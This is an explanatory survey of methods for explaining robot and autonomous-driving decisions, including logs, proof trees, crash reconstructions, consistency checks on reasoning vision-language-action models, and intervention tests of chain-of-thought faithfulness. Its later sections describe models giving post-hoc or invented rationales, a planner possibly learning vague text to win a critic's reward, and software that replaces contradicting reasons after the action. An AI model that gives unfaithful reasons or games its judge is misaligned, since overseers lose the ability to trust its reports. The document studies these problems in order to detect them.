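In SemaFORR, fixed rules act first. They can send the robot straight to a target in plain view or forbid a move that would bring it too close to an obstacle. If several moves remain, a set of "advisers" scores them. Each adviser is a small procedure with one aim, such as getting close to the target, and it gives every remaining move a score from 0 to 10. SemaFORR adds up the scores and picks the move with the highest total. In this example from Korpan and colleagues, it picks move 4:

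| Adviser's aim | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Support for move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Get far away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Use spots on frequent routes | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

The last column shows how strongly each adviser favours the chosen move over the others. WHY calculates this support as

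t = (c − m) / s

where c is the adviser's score for the move, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its scores for all the moves. The target adviser and the obstacle adviser both give move 4 a score of 10. But the obstacle adviser scores moves 2 and 3 almost as high, so its support for move 4 is only about half as strong.

WHY then converts the numbers into words. Support above 0.75 becomes "want", or "really want" above 1.5, with corresponding phrases for opposition. The explanation omits advisers whose support lies between −0.75 and 0.75. For move 4, the explanation is that the robot moved forward because it wanted to get close to the target, although it did not want to go somewhere it had already been.

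A companion can also ask how sure the robot is. To answer, WHY first measures disagreement among the advisers:

G = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the chosen move's total as a share of the highest possible total. Move 4 scored 22 out of 40, so p is 0.55 and G is almost 0.50, its maximum. WHY also calculates the overall support T by comparing the move's total with the totals of all the moves, using the same formula as for a single adviser. For move 4, T is 0.66. The confidence level is

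L = (0.5 − G) × T

This comes to nearly zero, so the robot's answer is that it is not sure, because its reasons conflict.

Korpan and colleagues tested WHY in a simulation in which a robot travelled to 230 destinations on a large office floor. WHY explained 107,902 decisions, taking an average of 2.52 milliseconds for each. The rules settled 22,982 of them and the advisers settled the other 84,920. The advisers disagreed on 67.15 per cent of the decisions they settled, as measured by G. The robot was "really sure" of only 2.44 per cent of the decisions the advisers settled.

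These explanations use the true inputs to each decision, but the wording can still mislead. The sentence about move 4 omits the obstacle adviser because its support, 0.71, falls just short of the 0.75 limit, yet that adviser decided the outcome. Without its scores, moves 3 and 4 would tie at 12 points each, and SemaFORR would choose between them at random. Korpan and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are ad hoc. They inspected thousands of decisions and put the limits where they seemed appropriate.

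The label "disagreement" is also misleading, because G depends only on the advisers' average score. If four advisers all gave a move 5 out of 10, they would agree perfectly, but G would be 0.5 and the robot would report that its reasons conflict. WHY reports a conflict whenever the average is between about 3.4 and 6.6. The figure of 67.15 per cent therefore counts moves with middling averages, and the advisers may have nearly agreed on some of them.

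Korpan and colleagues also suggest running WHY alongside a different controller and explaining that controller's moves by citing any advisers that happen to support them. These explanations would be justifications, since the advisers would have played no part in choosing the moves.

### Proof trees and behaviour trees

Robots that reason in logic can give the facts and rules behind a decision. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a robot arm that rearranges objects on a table. Its software contains rules, or axioms, such as "an object below another object cannot be picked up".

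Suppose someone asks why the robot picked up the blue block first. The software searches for a rule that would have blocked a later step of the plan at that moment. It finds that the robot needed the orange block next and that the blue block was on top of it. Picking up the blue block removed this obstacle, so the software gives the obstacle as the reason. For a "why not" question, the software looks for a rule that excluded the action. For example, the robot did not put the blue cube on a tennis ball because the ball has an irregular surface.

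The software explains a belief by building a proof tree. It starts with the belief and finds the rules that lead to it. It keeps the rules whose conditions hold, then explains each condition in the same way until no further rule applies. For instance, an object might be unstable because it has a small base, and it has a small base because it is big and rests on something small. If two rules support the same belief, the tree has a branch for each, and an answer that mentions only one is incomplete.

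An answer from a proof tree can report the robot's reasoning correctly and still be wrong about the world. Mota and Sridharan list incomplete knowledge and noisy sensors among the sources of wrong conclusions. Another is a low threshold for turning a probability into a logical fact. If the delivery robot accepted anything above 50 per cent as true, a pedestrian detected with 55 per cent probability would enter the proof as a certainty, and the explanation would not show the uncertainty.

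The robot arm also learns new rules and discards ones it has stopped using. An engineer explaining an action from last month therefore needs last month's rules as well as the log.

Many other robots run on behaviour trees, which are branching lists of checks and actions that the software repeatedly works through from left to right. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) record every change in the robot's variables and the result of every check and action. Their software builds a causal model from the structure of the tree and what designers know about how the variables affect one another. It then searches this model for reasons, much as their software did for the robot in the university entrance hall.

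In one example, a robot that runs memory exercises ends a task instead of repeating a sequence for the user. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. This explanation is correct if the model is correct, but it could be wrong if the designers overlooked an influence between two variables, or if part of the tree behaves randomly, which the method assumes does not happen.

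### Language models that write explanations from logs

Few people can read a raw log, so some developers have a language model explain it in plain words. Logs soon become too long for the model to process at once. Both *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) and *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describe retrieval as the usual remedy, in which software selects the entries that seem relevant and passes only those to the model. For the delivery robot, a search for entries about the crossing might find the record of the pedestrian but miss the record of the localization fault.

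The result is a post-hoc rationale, even though it draws on real records. A language model has learned from human writing that vehicles stop for pedestrians, so it can give that reason whether or not the log supports it.

Love and colleagues compared their causal model with language models that answered the same kinds of questions about behaviour trees. The language models consistently gave causally incorrect reasons, and the smaller model almost always named a variable that did not exist. The language models were also 4.5 to 45.8 times slower than the causal model. They included phi4 and deepseek-r1:32b, which were not among the strongest available, so the result may overstate how often current models make such errors. A stronger model might invent fewer variables but still choose the wrong cause from the real ones.

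Language models do better on questions about how a robot's software fits together. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) tested them on systems built with the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robotics software. The models answered between 95 and 100 per cent of the questions correctly. But 297 of the 300 wrong answers were about whether two components exchange messages, which an engineer needs to know to work out whether a detection could have reached the brakes.

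One way to limit invented reasons is to determine the reasons first and use the language model only to phrase them. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the language model a decision path, a chain of conditions leading to the action. But the method uses only observed states and actions, so the path may match the robot's behaviour without matching its computation. Rudin warned of the same problem in models that imitate other models.

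Developers can also check the finished text automatically. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), which deals with data about learners, requires every number in an explanation to come from the computed record. The text must give the observed value of every cited factor and its contribution to the result, and the contributions must add up to the stated estimate. A separate check tests whether the cited factors were the influential ones.

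A robot developer could borrow this approach. A program that looked up each object, variable and time from the rationale in the robot's log would catch an invented variable. If it also compared times, it would catch a rationale that cited the pedestrian the robot detected only after braking. It would not catch a rationale that cited a real, earlier detection that played no part in the stop, unless the log also recorded what each factor contributed.

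### Two crashes reconstructed from records

Investigators of two serious crashes had records detailed enough to trace what the software had done and correct some plausible explanations. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data.

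The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then alternated between the two. After that, it labelled her a bicycle, an unknown object and a bicycle again.

The log contained these labels, but the investigators had to know how the software was designed to understand why they mattered. Each time the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting where it would go next. It therefore treated the woman as stationary or as travelling along the neighbouring lane, and did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

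The car had already begun to slow, from 44.6 mph at 2.5 seconds before impact to 43.8 mph one second later. A rationale such as "I slowed because I detected something ahead" would fit the timing, because the detection came first, but it would be false. The car was slowing for a right turn on its planned route, and the log contained the plan, which the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact.

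The choice of record matters too. In the video from the car's forward-facing cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Anyone who relied on the video would conclude that the car detected her more than three seconds later than it did. The NTSB also compared Uber's data on the car's motion with data from Volvo's recorders and found them consistent, which makes a fault in either log less likely.

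The car planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, but because of a communication delay, the investigators could not tell whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. Volvo's own collision-avoidance system recorded nothing because it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, so the lack of a recorded warning is not evidence that the system would have missed the woman.

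The other crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet further, dragging her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a technical review of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

According to Exponent, the car moved off again because its software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side collision. Just before impact, the laser sensors that the collision software used to track objects had only the woman's raised leg in view, and the software placed her beside the car. After a side collision, the software was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the car's position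 as a place to stop.

The final stop resembles the delivery robot's. The car stopped because its left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', which the software treated as a malfunction. The sensors briefly detected the woman's legs, but the software never classified or tracked them. The records therefore contradict the rationale "I stopped because a person was under the car", although it would be convincing. The woman's body probably held the wheel back, so she may have helped to cause the stop physically, but not because the car recognised her.

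Exponent also ruled out a plausible cause of the car's second movement, a repeat of the Tempe failure. Shortly before the collision, the software kept losing its classification of the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because, after a collision, the software treats everything that is not a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. The software's error about her position contributed to the second movement.

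Outsiders cannot fully check this account. Exponent examined frame-by-frame data and interviewed Cruise employees, but it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. The published version of its report is heavily redacted. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre that studies law and technology, describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash from the same published reports, so his paper does not independently confirm the data.

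### Logs of end-to-end networks

In both crashes, the investigators could identify causes because the software passed labelled results between its parts, such as the type of an object, its predicted path or the side of a collision. An end-to-end network is a single trained model that turns camera images into a path. Its log contains the images, the ego state and the path, but not necessarily any labelled steps in between. Cruise's software had a smaller version of this problem because it used a neural network to predict how other road users would move. A log can show which paths such a network predicted, but not which details of the scene led to them.

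Suppose the delivery robot runs on a VLA, and the camera picture from 12.10 seconds shows a pedestrian at the kerb. The picture confirms that the network received this information, but the network may have acted on a red light or the ego state instead. The engineer therefore has to mark the claim that the pedestrian affected the decision as unrecorded. The log may also contain the network's sentence about the pedestrian, but she can't use it as evidence because it is the claim she is testing.

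She can still refute some rationales. If every picture before 12.30 seconds shows an empty pavement, a pedestrian cannot have caused the robot to brake at 12.50 seconds.

Saving more data does not solve the problem by itself. The robot could store every number inside its network at every moment, but none of them would come with a label such as "braking for this pedestrian". Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, write that the reasons behind behaviour are not accessible when a black-box model produces it. This is true for an engineer who can only read the log. If she can also run the network again, she can remove the pedestrian from the stored pictures and check whether the network still outputs a command to stop.

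## Checking that scene, rationale and action agree

A reasoning VLA is an end-to-end network, so its log has no labelled steps, but it does contain a picture, some text and a path. An engineer can compare these before changing anything or running the network again. This consistency check tests whether the scene, rationale and action agree. If the delivery robot's text mentions a pedestrian but the picture shows an empty pavement, or the text describes a stop but the path continues across the road, something is wrong with the rationale, the action or both.

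Foutter and colleagues designed a set of these checks for driving models, trained a small model to apply them, and used that model to train a planner. They also worked out how agreement relates to faithfulness, which matters because a program can run the checks on thousands of decisions, and people can easily mistake a high score for proof of faithfulness.

### Five checks along a chain

The planner takes an observation (o) and writes a scene description (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre (z₃), then outputs a path (a). The manoeuvre has one label for speed, such as "yield", and one for steering, such as "lane keeping". The path has 24 points that cover the next six seconds.

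Each check compares two items in this chain. The table names each check and shows how the delivery robot could fail it.

| Check | Items compared | A failure by the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Image and scene description | The text describes a person at the kerb, but the picture shows a litter bin |
| Premise | Scene description and justification | The description mentions an empty pavement, but the justification cites a pedestrian |
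| Manoeuvre | Justification and manoeuvre | The justification is that a person is about to cross, but the label is "proceed" |
| Path | Manoeuvre and path | The label is "yield", but the path keeps full speed |
| Follow-through | Justification and path | The justification promises to wait at the kerb, but the path only slows down |

The follow-through check is useful even with the manoeuvre linking the justification to the path, because "yield" is a loose label. A robot that slows a little and then passes in front of the pedestrian might satisfy "yield" even if its stated plan was to wait at the kerb.

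Foutter and colleagues write R(u, v) = 1 if items u and v agree in meaning and 0 if they do not. The consistency score of a whole trace, meaning the text and path from one decision, is the product of the five results:

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

One failure is enough to make the score 0.

### When the text carries the decision

A reader can observe agreement, but faithfulness concerns causes. Foutter and colleagues define a strict form of it, which they call mechanistic faithfulness. They begin by assuming that each item depends only on the one before it:

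π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

This is narrower than the general formula for a reasoning VLA, in which the network can use the images at every step. Here the scene description must contain everything needed for the justification, and the manoeuvre must contain everything needed for the path.

The definition itself is about intervention. Suppose someone overwrites stage k of the text with different text z′ and lets the network continue from there. The policy is mechanistically faithful if, for every stage and every replacement,

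p(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, z₁ … zₖ₋₁) = E[p(a | z₃)]

The "do" marks a value that someone imposed rather than one the network generated. E is an average over the later text that the network generates from z′. In words, the path must follow from the new text alone. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car's path must turn right, even though the images originally led the network to keep its lane.

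Foutter and colleagues consider this test impractical to train on directly because it requires controlled changes to the generated text, so they use the consistency score as a substitute.

### Why passing does not prove faithfulness

They justify the substitute by arguing that a mechanistically faithful policy passes every check if the judge of agreement is perfect. The network generates each item from its predecessor, so neighbouring items must agree. The justification and the path are not neighbours, but the justification can affect the path only through the manoeuvre, so the path's contents must trace back to the justification. If all five pairs agree, the score is 1.

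This proof assumes that the network uses words in their ordinary sense, which the definition doesn't require. If a network speeds up whenever it has written "yield", the text completely controls the path, so the policy meets the causal definition but fails the path check. A misperception can have a similar effect. If the delivery robot mistakes a litter bin for a person, writes that a person is about to cross and stops because of that sentence, the text is the real cause of the stop, but the trace fails the description check. A failed check therefore shows that there is a fault, but the engineer still has to find out whether the text misstated the reason for the decision or correctly stated the reason for a bad decision.

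Agreement between scene, rationale and action does not show that the rationale is faithful, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. If the delivery robot's network stops the robot only because the ego state shows falling speed, it can still describe the pedestrian accurately, give a sensible justification and output the label "yield", and so pass all five checks.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a real model with this problem. The researchers tested three driving models in the CARLA simulator. They used language models to label the action each text called for, then compared it with the speed change the driving model commanded. They counted the two as agreeing if at least one of accelerating, holding speed or slowing down was compatible with both.

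The ORION model's actions matched its own text 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. But Nguyen and colleagues also inserted a text that made ORION brake, and when they shuffled the words of that text into nonsense, its effect on the path hardly changed. They concluded that ORION's text and actions agree because both respond to the same images.

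ORION's text had other faults that comparing it only with the action would miss. In scenarios with pedestrians, 60 to 72 per cent of its texts mentioned things that weren't there. The researchers also read 126 texts by hand and found that in 14.3 per cent of them, ORION's answers about the scene, the objects and the driving decision contradicted one another. These faults support Foutter and colleagues' argument for checking every link, since developers who test consistency often compare only the text with the action.

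Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, showed the opposite pattern. Its agreement fell as low as 13 per cent when it approached a car blocking its lane, but its path responded to the meaning of inserted text. Timing explained part of the disagreement. The model braked early and was already crawling while its text still called for slowing down, and the check counted this as a mismatch. Alpamayo had learned from real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that the unfamiliar simulator probably exaggerated the influence of its text.

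### Does each step depend only on the one before?

Foutter and colleagues call their chain assumption strong, but adopt it partly because it lets them check each link separately. No useful driver could satisfy the assumption literally. Their list of manoeuvres allows fewer than 100 combinations of labels, while a path consists of 72 numbers, giving a forward position, a sideways position and a heading for each of 24 points. "Turn right" does not specify how far away the corner is or how tightly the road bends, so a network that generated its path from those two words alone would lack the information it needs to follow the road.

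The training text also departs from the chain. Each justification has to explain the manoeuvre using both the scene and the car's objective, such as turning left at a junction. The planner receives the objective as an input, but the scene description omits it, so a justification for turning left cannot follow from the description alone.

Other driving models don't fit the chain either. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in which the path depends on both the text and the scene. Changing the text's meaning moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did.

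A more realistic requirement would let the text determine the manoeuvre and the images supply the geometry. Changing "yield" to "proceed" in the text would then have to change whether the delivery robot stops, but the robot could still use the images to find the kerb. The five checks remain useful under this weaker requirement, but passing them proves even less. The network is now allowed to use the images directly when planning its path, and nobody can tell from a finished trace how much of the decision came directly from them.

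### Better paths without better reasons

Before building their own planner, Foutter and colleagues examined whether a model that drives better also gives better reasons. They compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving samples. One had only learned to imitate recorded examples (supervised training), while the other had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is trained to favour those that earn a higher reward.

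An annotator saw the camera image and both texts, then judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The researchers separately measured sideways and forward error to record which version's path was closer to the vehicle's actual path.

Reinforcement learning improved the sideways position most reliably when the annotator also preferred the text from the version trained with it. But it often improved the path even when the text was unchanged or worse. Forward error fell by similar amounts whether or not the text matched the scene, as long as the two versions' texts were of similar quality. The imitation-only version did better only when the text had changed and both versions were wrong about the scene. Foutter and colleagues describe the link between reasoning quality and driving as weak and inconclusive.

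The small sample limits the conclusions. The 200 samples were split into six categories, averaging about 33 each, and a 60 per cent win rate in a group that size could easily arise by chance. A single annotator also made all the judgements. Even if a path improves while the text stays the same, the network may not be bypassing the text, because it may have become better at carrying out the same manoeuvre.

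### A judge, four annotators and a critic

For larger numbers of traces, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, as a judge. It received the text, the camera image, a top-down plot of the path and a graph of speed over time, and returned a verdict on each check. To test its verdicts, four people independently judged the same 100 traces.

Simple agreement can flatter a judge. If nearly all traces are consistent, two raters who pass almost everything will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

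κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater chooses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Check | Gemini agreed with the majority | κ, Gemini and majority | Mean κ, Gemini and each person | Mean κ between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 78 of 90 (87%) | 0.683 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
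| Premise | 79 of 91 (87%) | 0.523 | 0.385 | 0.526 |
| Manoeuvre | 90 of 95 (95%) | 0.832 | 0.720 | 0.685 |
| Path | 83 of 94 (88%) | 0.734 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Follow-through | 83 of 94 (88%) | 0.740 | 0.628 | 0.587 |

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was high on the premise check. Gemini matched the majority on 87 per cent of traces, but the reported kappa implies that chance would have produced about 72 per cent agreement. On this check, Gemini also agreed with the four individual annotators less than they agreed with one another, whereas on the other checks the two levels of agreement were similar.

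The totals fall short of 100 because the researchers left out traces on which the annotators split two against two. Those are the hardest cases, so the accuracy figures cover only the easier ones. The annotators also disagreed about what counts as an accurate description. One annotator's kappa with each of the other three was only 0.26 or 0.27, while the kappas among those three ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

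Gemini's instructions also differ from the formal definition in a way that affects faithfulness. The formal premise check compares the justification with the scene description, to catch justifications that did not come from it. Foutter and colleagues instead told Gemini to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. Suppose the delivery robot's description leaves out a pedestrian visible in the image, and its justification then cites that pedestrian. Gemini could pass both the description and the justification, although the justification cannot have come from the description.

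The instructions also let vague text pass. A justification passes the follow-through check if it contains no specific claim about movement, and soft language doesn't count as a claim. "The robot proceeds with care, given its surroundings" would pass with almost any path. An engineer who uses a judge like this should also record how many justifications are specific enough to fail.

Gemini then labeled 40,000 traces. A quarter were texts that Gemini had written for recorded drives, and another quarter came from the planner after supervised training. The other half contained planted errors. In half of these, the researchers had swapped one item with the corresponding item from another drive, and in the rest, Gemini had rewritten one item to create a subtle contradiction. The researchers drew the 100 traces for the human comparison evenly from this mixture, so roughly half would have contained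 planted errors. Such errors may be easier to spot than a planner's own mistakes.

The researchers used the labels to train Pinocchio, a much smaller vision-language model that acts as a critic by estimating the probability that two items agree. They tested it on 250 labels held back from training and measured balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on consistent and inconsistent pairs. It scored 0.87 overall, with 0.94 on the manoeuvre check, 0.90 on follow-through, 0.88 on the path, 0.81 on the description and 0.78 on the premise. These figures measure how well the critic reproduces Gemini's verdicts, so it can score highly by repeating Gemini's mistakes where Gemini and the annotators disagree.

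### Training a planner to pass

Foutter and colleagues then used the critic to reward a planner. For each of about 100,000 driving scenarios, the planner generated 16 answers, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward had three equally weighted parts:

reward = −ADE + Σ log c + format

ADE is the average displacement error, the mean distance in metres between the planned path and the path the car took. The letter c stands for the critic's probability of agreement, and the sum covers all five checks. The last part penalises answers with the wrong structure.

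The logarithm penalises a clear failure heavily. If the critic's probability on one check falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the reward drops by log(0.9 / 0.01), or about 4.5. A path 4.5 metres further from the real one would reduce the reward by the same amount.

All the planners started from the same supervised version. The researchers trained one to reduce path error alone. They trained another using ratings from a general-purpose vision-language model, which scored from 0 to 5 how well the planner's reasoning matched a reference written for the same drive. The training drives came from the United States, but Gemini judged the results on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany. The final column is the product of the five pass rates, which would be the share of traces that pass every check if failures on different checks were independent.

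| Training | Path error (m) | Description | Premise | Manoeuvre | Path | Follow-through | Passed all five | Product of the five rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.117 | 48.0% | 68.5% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% | 8% |
| Path error | 4.169 | 51.7% | 72.7% | 95.5% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% | 16% |
| Judge reward | 4.282 | 76.9% | 89.9% | 97.4% | 78.3% | 64.8% | 57.5% | 34% |
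| Critic (Pinocchio) | 4.324 | 69.2% | 86.4% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% | 34% |

Training with the critic more than doubled the share of fully consistent traces compared with supervised training, but nearly four in ten traces still failed at least one check. Path error was 3.7 per cent higher than after training on path error alone.

Training on path error raised consistency from 27.7 to 43.4 per cent without rewarding the text. Most of the gain came from the path and follow-through checks. A planner whose paths are closer to real driving will more often slow down when its text calls for slowing down, even if the text has no more influence than before. Consistency can therefore rise just because the driving has improved.

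The critic-trained planner reportedly passed every check in 61.4 per cent of traces, far above the 34 per cent expected if failures were independent, so the failures must cluster in the same traces. Per 100 traces, the planner failed about 94 checks, all within about 39 traces, or 2.4 per failing trace. A single error can fail more than one check. If the network detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the description and the justification may both mention one. If the car speeds up when its stated plan was to yield, it fails both the path and the follow-through checks. Gemini also gave all its verdicts on a trace in a single reply, which could have made them more alike. Passing all five checks is therefore much weaker evidence than passing five independent tests would be.

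The planner trained on the judge reward failed about 93 checks per 100 traces, slightly fewer than the critic-trained planner, but its failures were less clustered. They fell in 42.5 of every 100 traces, compared with 38.6 for the critic-trained planner, and this difference accounts for the critic-trained planner's entire lead of 3.9 percentage points. The critic-trained planner was better at following its text but worse at describing the scene. On about 15,000 American scenarios, its lead shrank to 2.4 points (64.8 per cent against 62.4).

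That lead may also depend on how Gemini judges justifications, because Gemini labelled the data that trained the critic, the critic rewarded the planner, and Gemini then scored the planner. If Gemini tends to pass vague justifications, the planner could have learned to write vaguely, and the final score would count this as an improvement. The model behind the judge reward was not trained on Gemini's verdicts, although it used reference text that Gemini had written. Foutter and colleagues also painted hazards into real scenes to see whether planners would react, but Gemini judged those reactions too. Scores from people or an unrelated judge model would show how much of the lead depends on using Gemini as the judge.

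Two further rewards came closer to testing whether the text affected the planner's path. One favoured text that raised the planner's confidence in its own path. After training with it, 25.0 per cent of traces passed all five checks, fewer than after supervised training. The other favoured paths that were more probable after the planner's own text than after text supporting a different manoeuvre. With that reward, 43.9 per cent passed, about the same as after training on path error. So rewarding a statistical link between text and path didn't make them agree in meaning, and these results don't show that making them agree strengthened the causal link.

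### Agreement made after the fact

The planner can raise the critic's reward by changing either its path or its text so that the two agree. Changing the text may be easier, because a description or justification can take many forms, while the reward for low path error ties the path to what a driver did. The slightly higher path error suggests that some paths did change, but we cannot tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from each kind of change.

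Gemini wrote the text the planner first learned from, and fitted it to actions it already knew. It was shown the camera image with the car's actual path drawn in red, a plot of that path, and a graph of the car's speed over the next six seconds. Foutter and colleagues instructed it not to mention any of these in the scene description or the justification. The resulting text reads like reasoning that came before the manoeuvre, but it consists of post-hoc rationales, like the sentences that Kim and colleagues' annotators wrote.

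Software can also rewrite a rationale while a system is running. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied groups of language-model agents that decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. The model wrote an answer and a one-sentence reason. The software then estimated the probability the model gave each option and picked the action at random, weighted by those probabilities. The action could therefore contradict the reason the model had just written.

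In the runs where agents could read one another's reasons, the stated reasons contradicted the drawn action in 27.2 per cent of 92,874 decisions. The software discarded these reasons and asked the model for new ones that fitted the action. This produced replacement reasons in 11.0 per cent of all decisions and left 16.2 per cent with no reason. Magistrali and Shani describe the replacements as post hoc justifications and warn that a generated rationale is not evidence of the model's internal reasoning.

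A consistency check on the finished records would find almost no contradictions between reason and action. But about 13 per cent of the surviving reasons (11.0 out of 83.8) came after the action, so they could not have caused it. If the software had kept the original reasons, the check would have found a contradiction in more than a quarter of decisions. The filter removed this evidence of the problem without changing how the agents chose their actions.

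The same kind of filter can work in the other direction. Foutter and colleagues mention an earlier method in which a robot's software discards candidate actions that don't match the written plan. The plan then helps determine what the robot does, because a different plan would let a different action through. The robot's text and action agree because the text affected the action, though the stated reason for the plan could still be false.

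Finished records from the two systems could look equally consistent, so the engineer needs the intermediate versions to tell them apart. The delivery robot should log every draft of its rationale and every action its software rejected, with timestamps to show whether the reason or the action came first.

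## Editing the rationale to see whether the action changes

A robot's rationale can agree with its action because the rationale helped cause the action, or because both came from the same images. An engineer can distinguish these cases by editing the rationale and checking whether the action changes with it. Foutter and colleagues use this intervention to define mechanistic faithfulness. The test requires only a stored scene, a copy of the network and a way to insert text before the network generates its action.

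### Running the test

The engineer loads the images and ego state from one decision and fixes the random seed, the number that determines the network's random choices, so that identical inputs give identical outputs. She has the network write its rationale, edits it, and then has the network generate only the action from the original observation and the edited rationale. She then measures how far the new path is from the original, for example by their average displacement.

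Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second and plans to stop after 1.2 metres. The table shows how far it should plan to travel in the next three seconds after each edit, first if the text determines whether it stops and then if the network ignores the text.

| Edit | Text the network receives | Text decides | Text ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "A pedestrian is about to cross, so I am stopping" | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
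| Paraphrase | "I am stopping because someone is about to step into the road" | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| Truncation | "A pedestrian is about to cross" | Uncertain | 1.2 m |
| Deletion | No text | Uncertain | 1.2 m |
| Contrary decision | "The crossing is clear, so I am driving on" | 4.5 m | 1.2 m |

Deleting or truncating the rationale gives uncertain results because a network that normally follows its text may rely on the images when the text is missing. The robot would then take the same action, such as stopping, even though the text affects its decisions when present. Changing the rationale to state a contrary decision is a stricter test because the text and the images then support different actions.

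The paraphrase is the control. If rewording the sentence moves the path as far as reversing the decision does, the network is reacting to unfamiliar wording and not to meaning. The engineer can therefore subtract the paraphrase's effect from that of the contrary decision:

effect of meaning = d(contrary) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the distance between the original path and the path after the edit. The direction of the change also matters, because if the robot swerves into a wall after receiving "I am driving on", d is large but the robot has not done what the text called for. A control is also necessary, because in Nguyen and colleagues' test of ORION, shuffling the inserted text into nonsense hardly changed its effect.

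A contrary decision in the text also creates a mismatch with the scene, which was rare in the network's training data. The network might ignore its text only when the two conflict, or behave erratically when they do. The engineer can reduce this problem by choosing scenes where either decision would be reasonable, such as one with a pedestrian standing two metres from the kerb.

Even a clear result shows only whether the text affects the action. If the engineer replaces "pedestrian" with "red light" and leaves "I am stopping" in place, a network that follows its text should still stop. To test whether a pedestrian led the network to write the original sentence, she has to change the scene.

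### What language-model research found first

The method comes from research on language models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning before each answer. The researchers then intervened in four ways:

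- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once.
- They had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, and let the tested model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether the extra computation alone improved the answers.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the reasoning, in case the phrasing carried hidden information.

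In one algebra problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. When an inserted mistake changed 24 to 20 in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent, so the written reasoning had affected the answer.

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent on three sets of science questions. The dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy. Reasoning can also influence decisions without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 per cent.

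On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate test, models relied less on their reasoning when addition problems were easier. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on its written reasoning when it can already predict the answer. If driving models behave similarly, their text will matter least in routine driving, so a test on empty roads will reveal little about how much the text matters at busy junctions.

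Lanham and colleagues had no independent knowledge of how the model reached its answers, so they presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that the reasoning was faithful.

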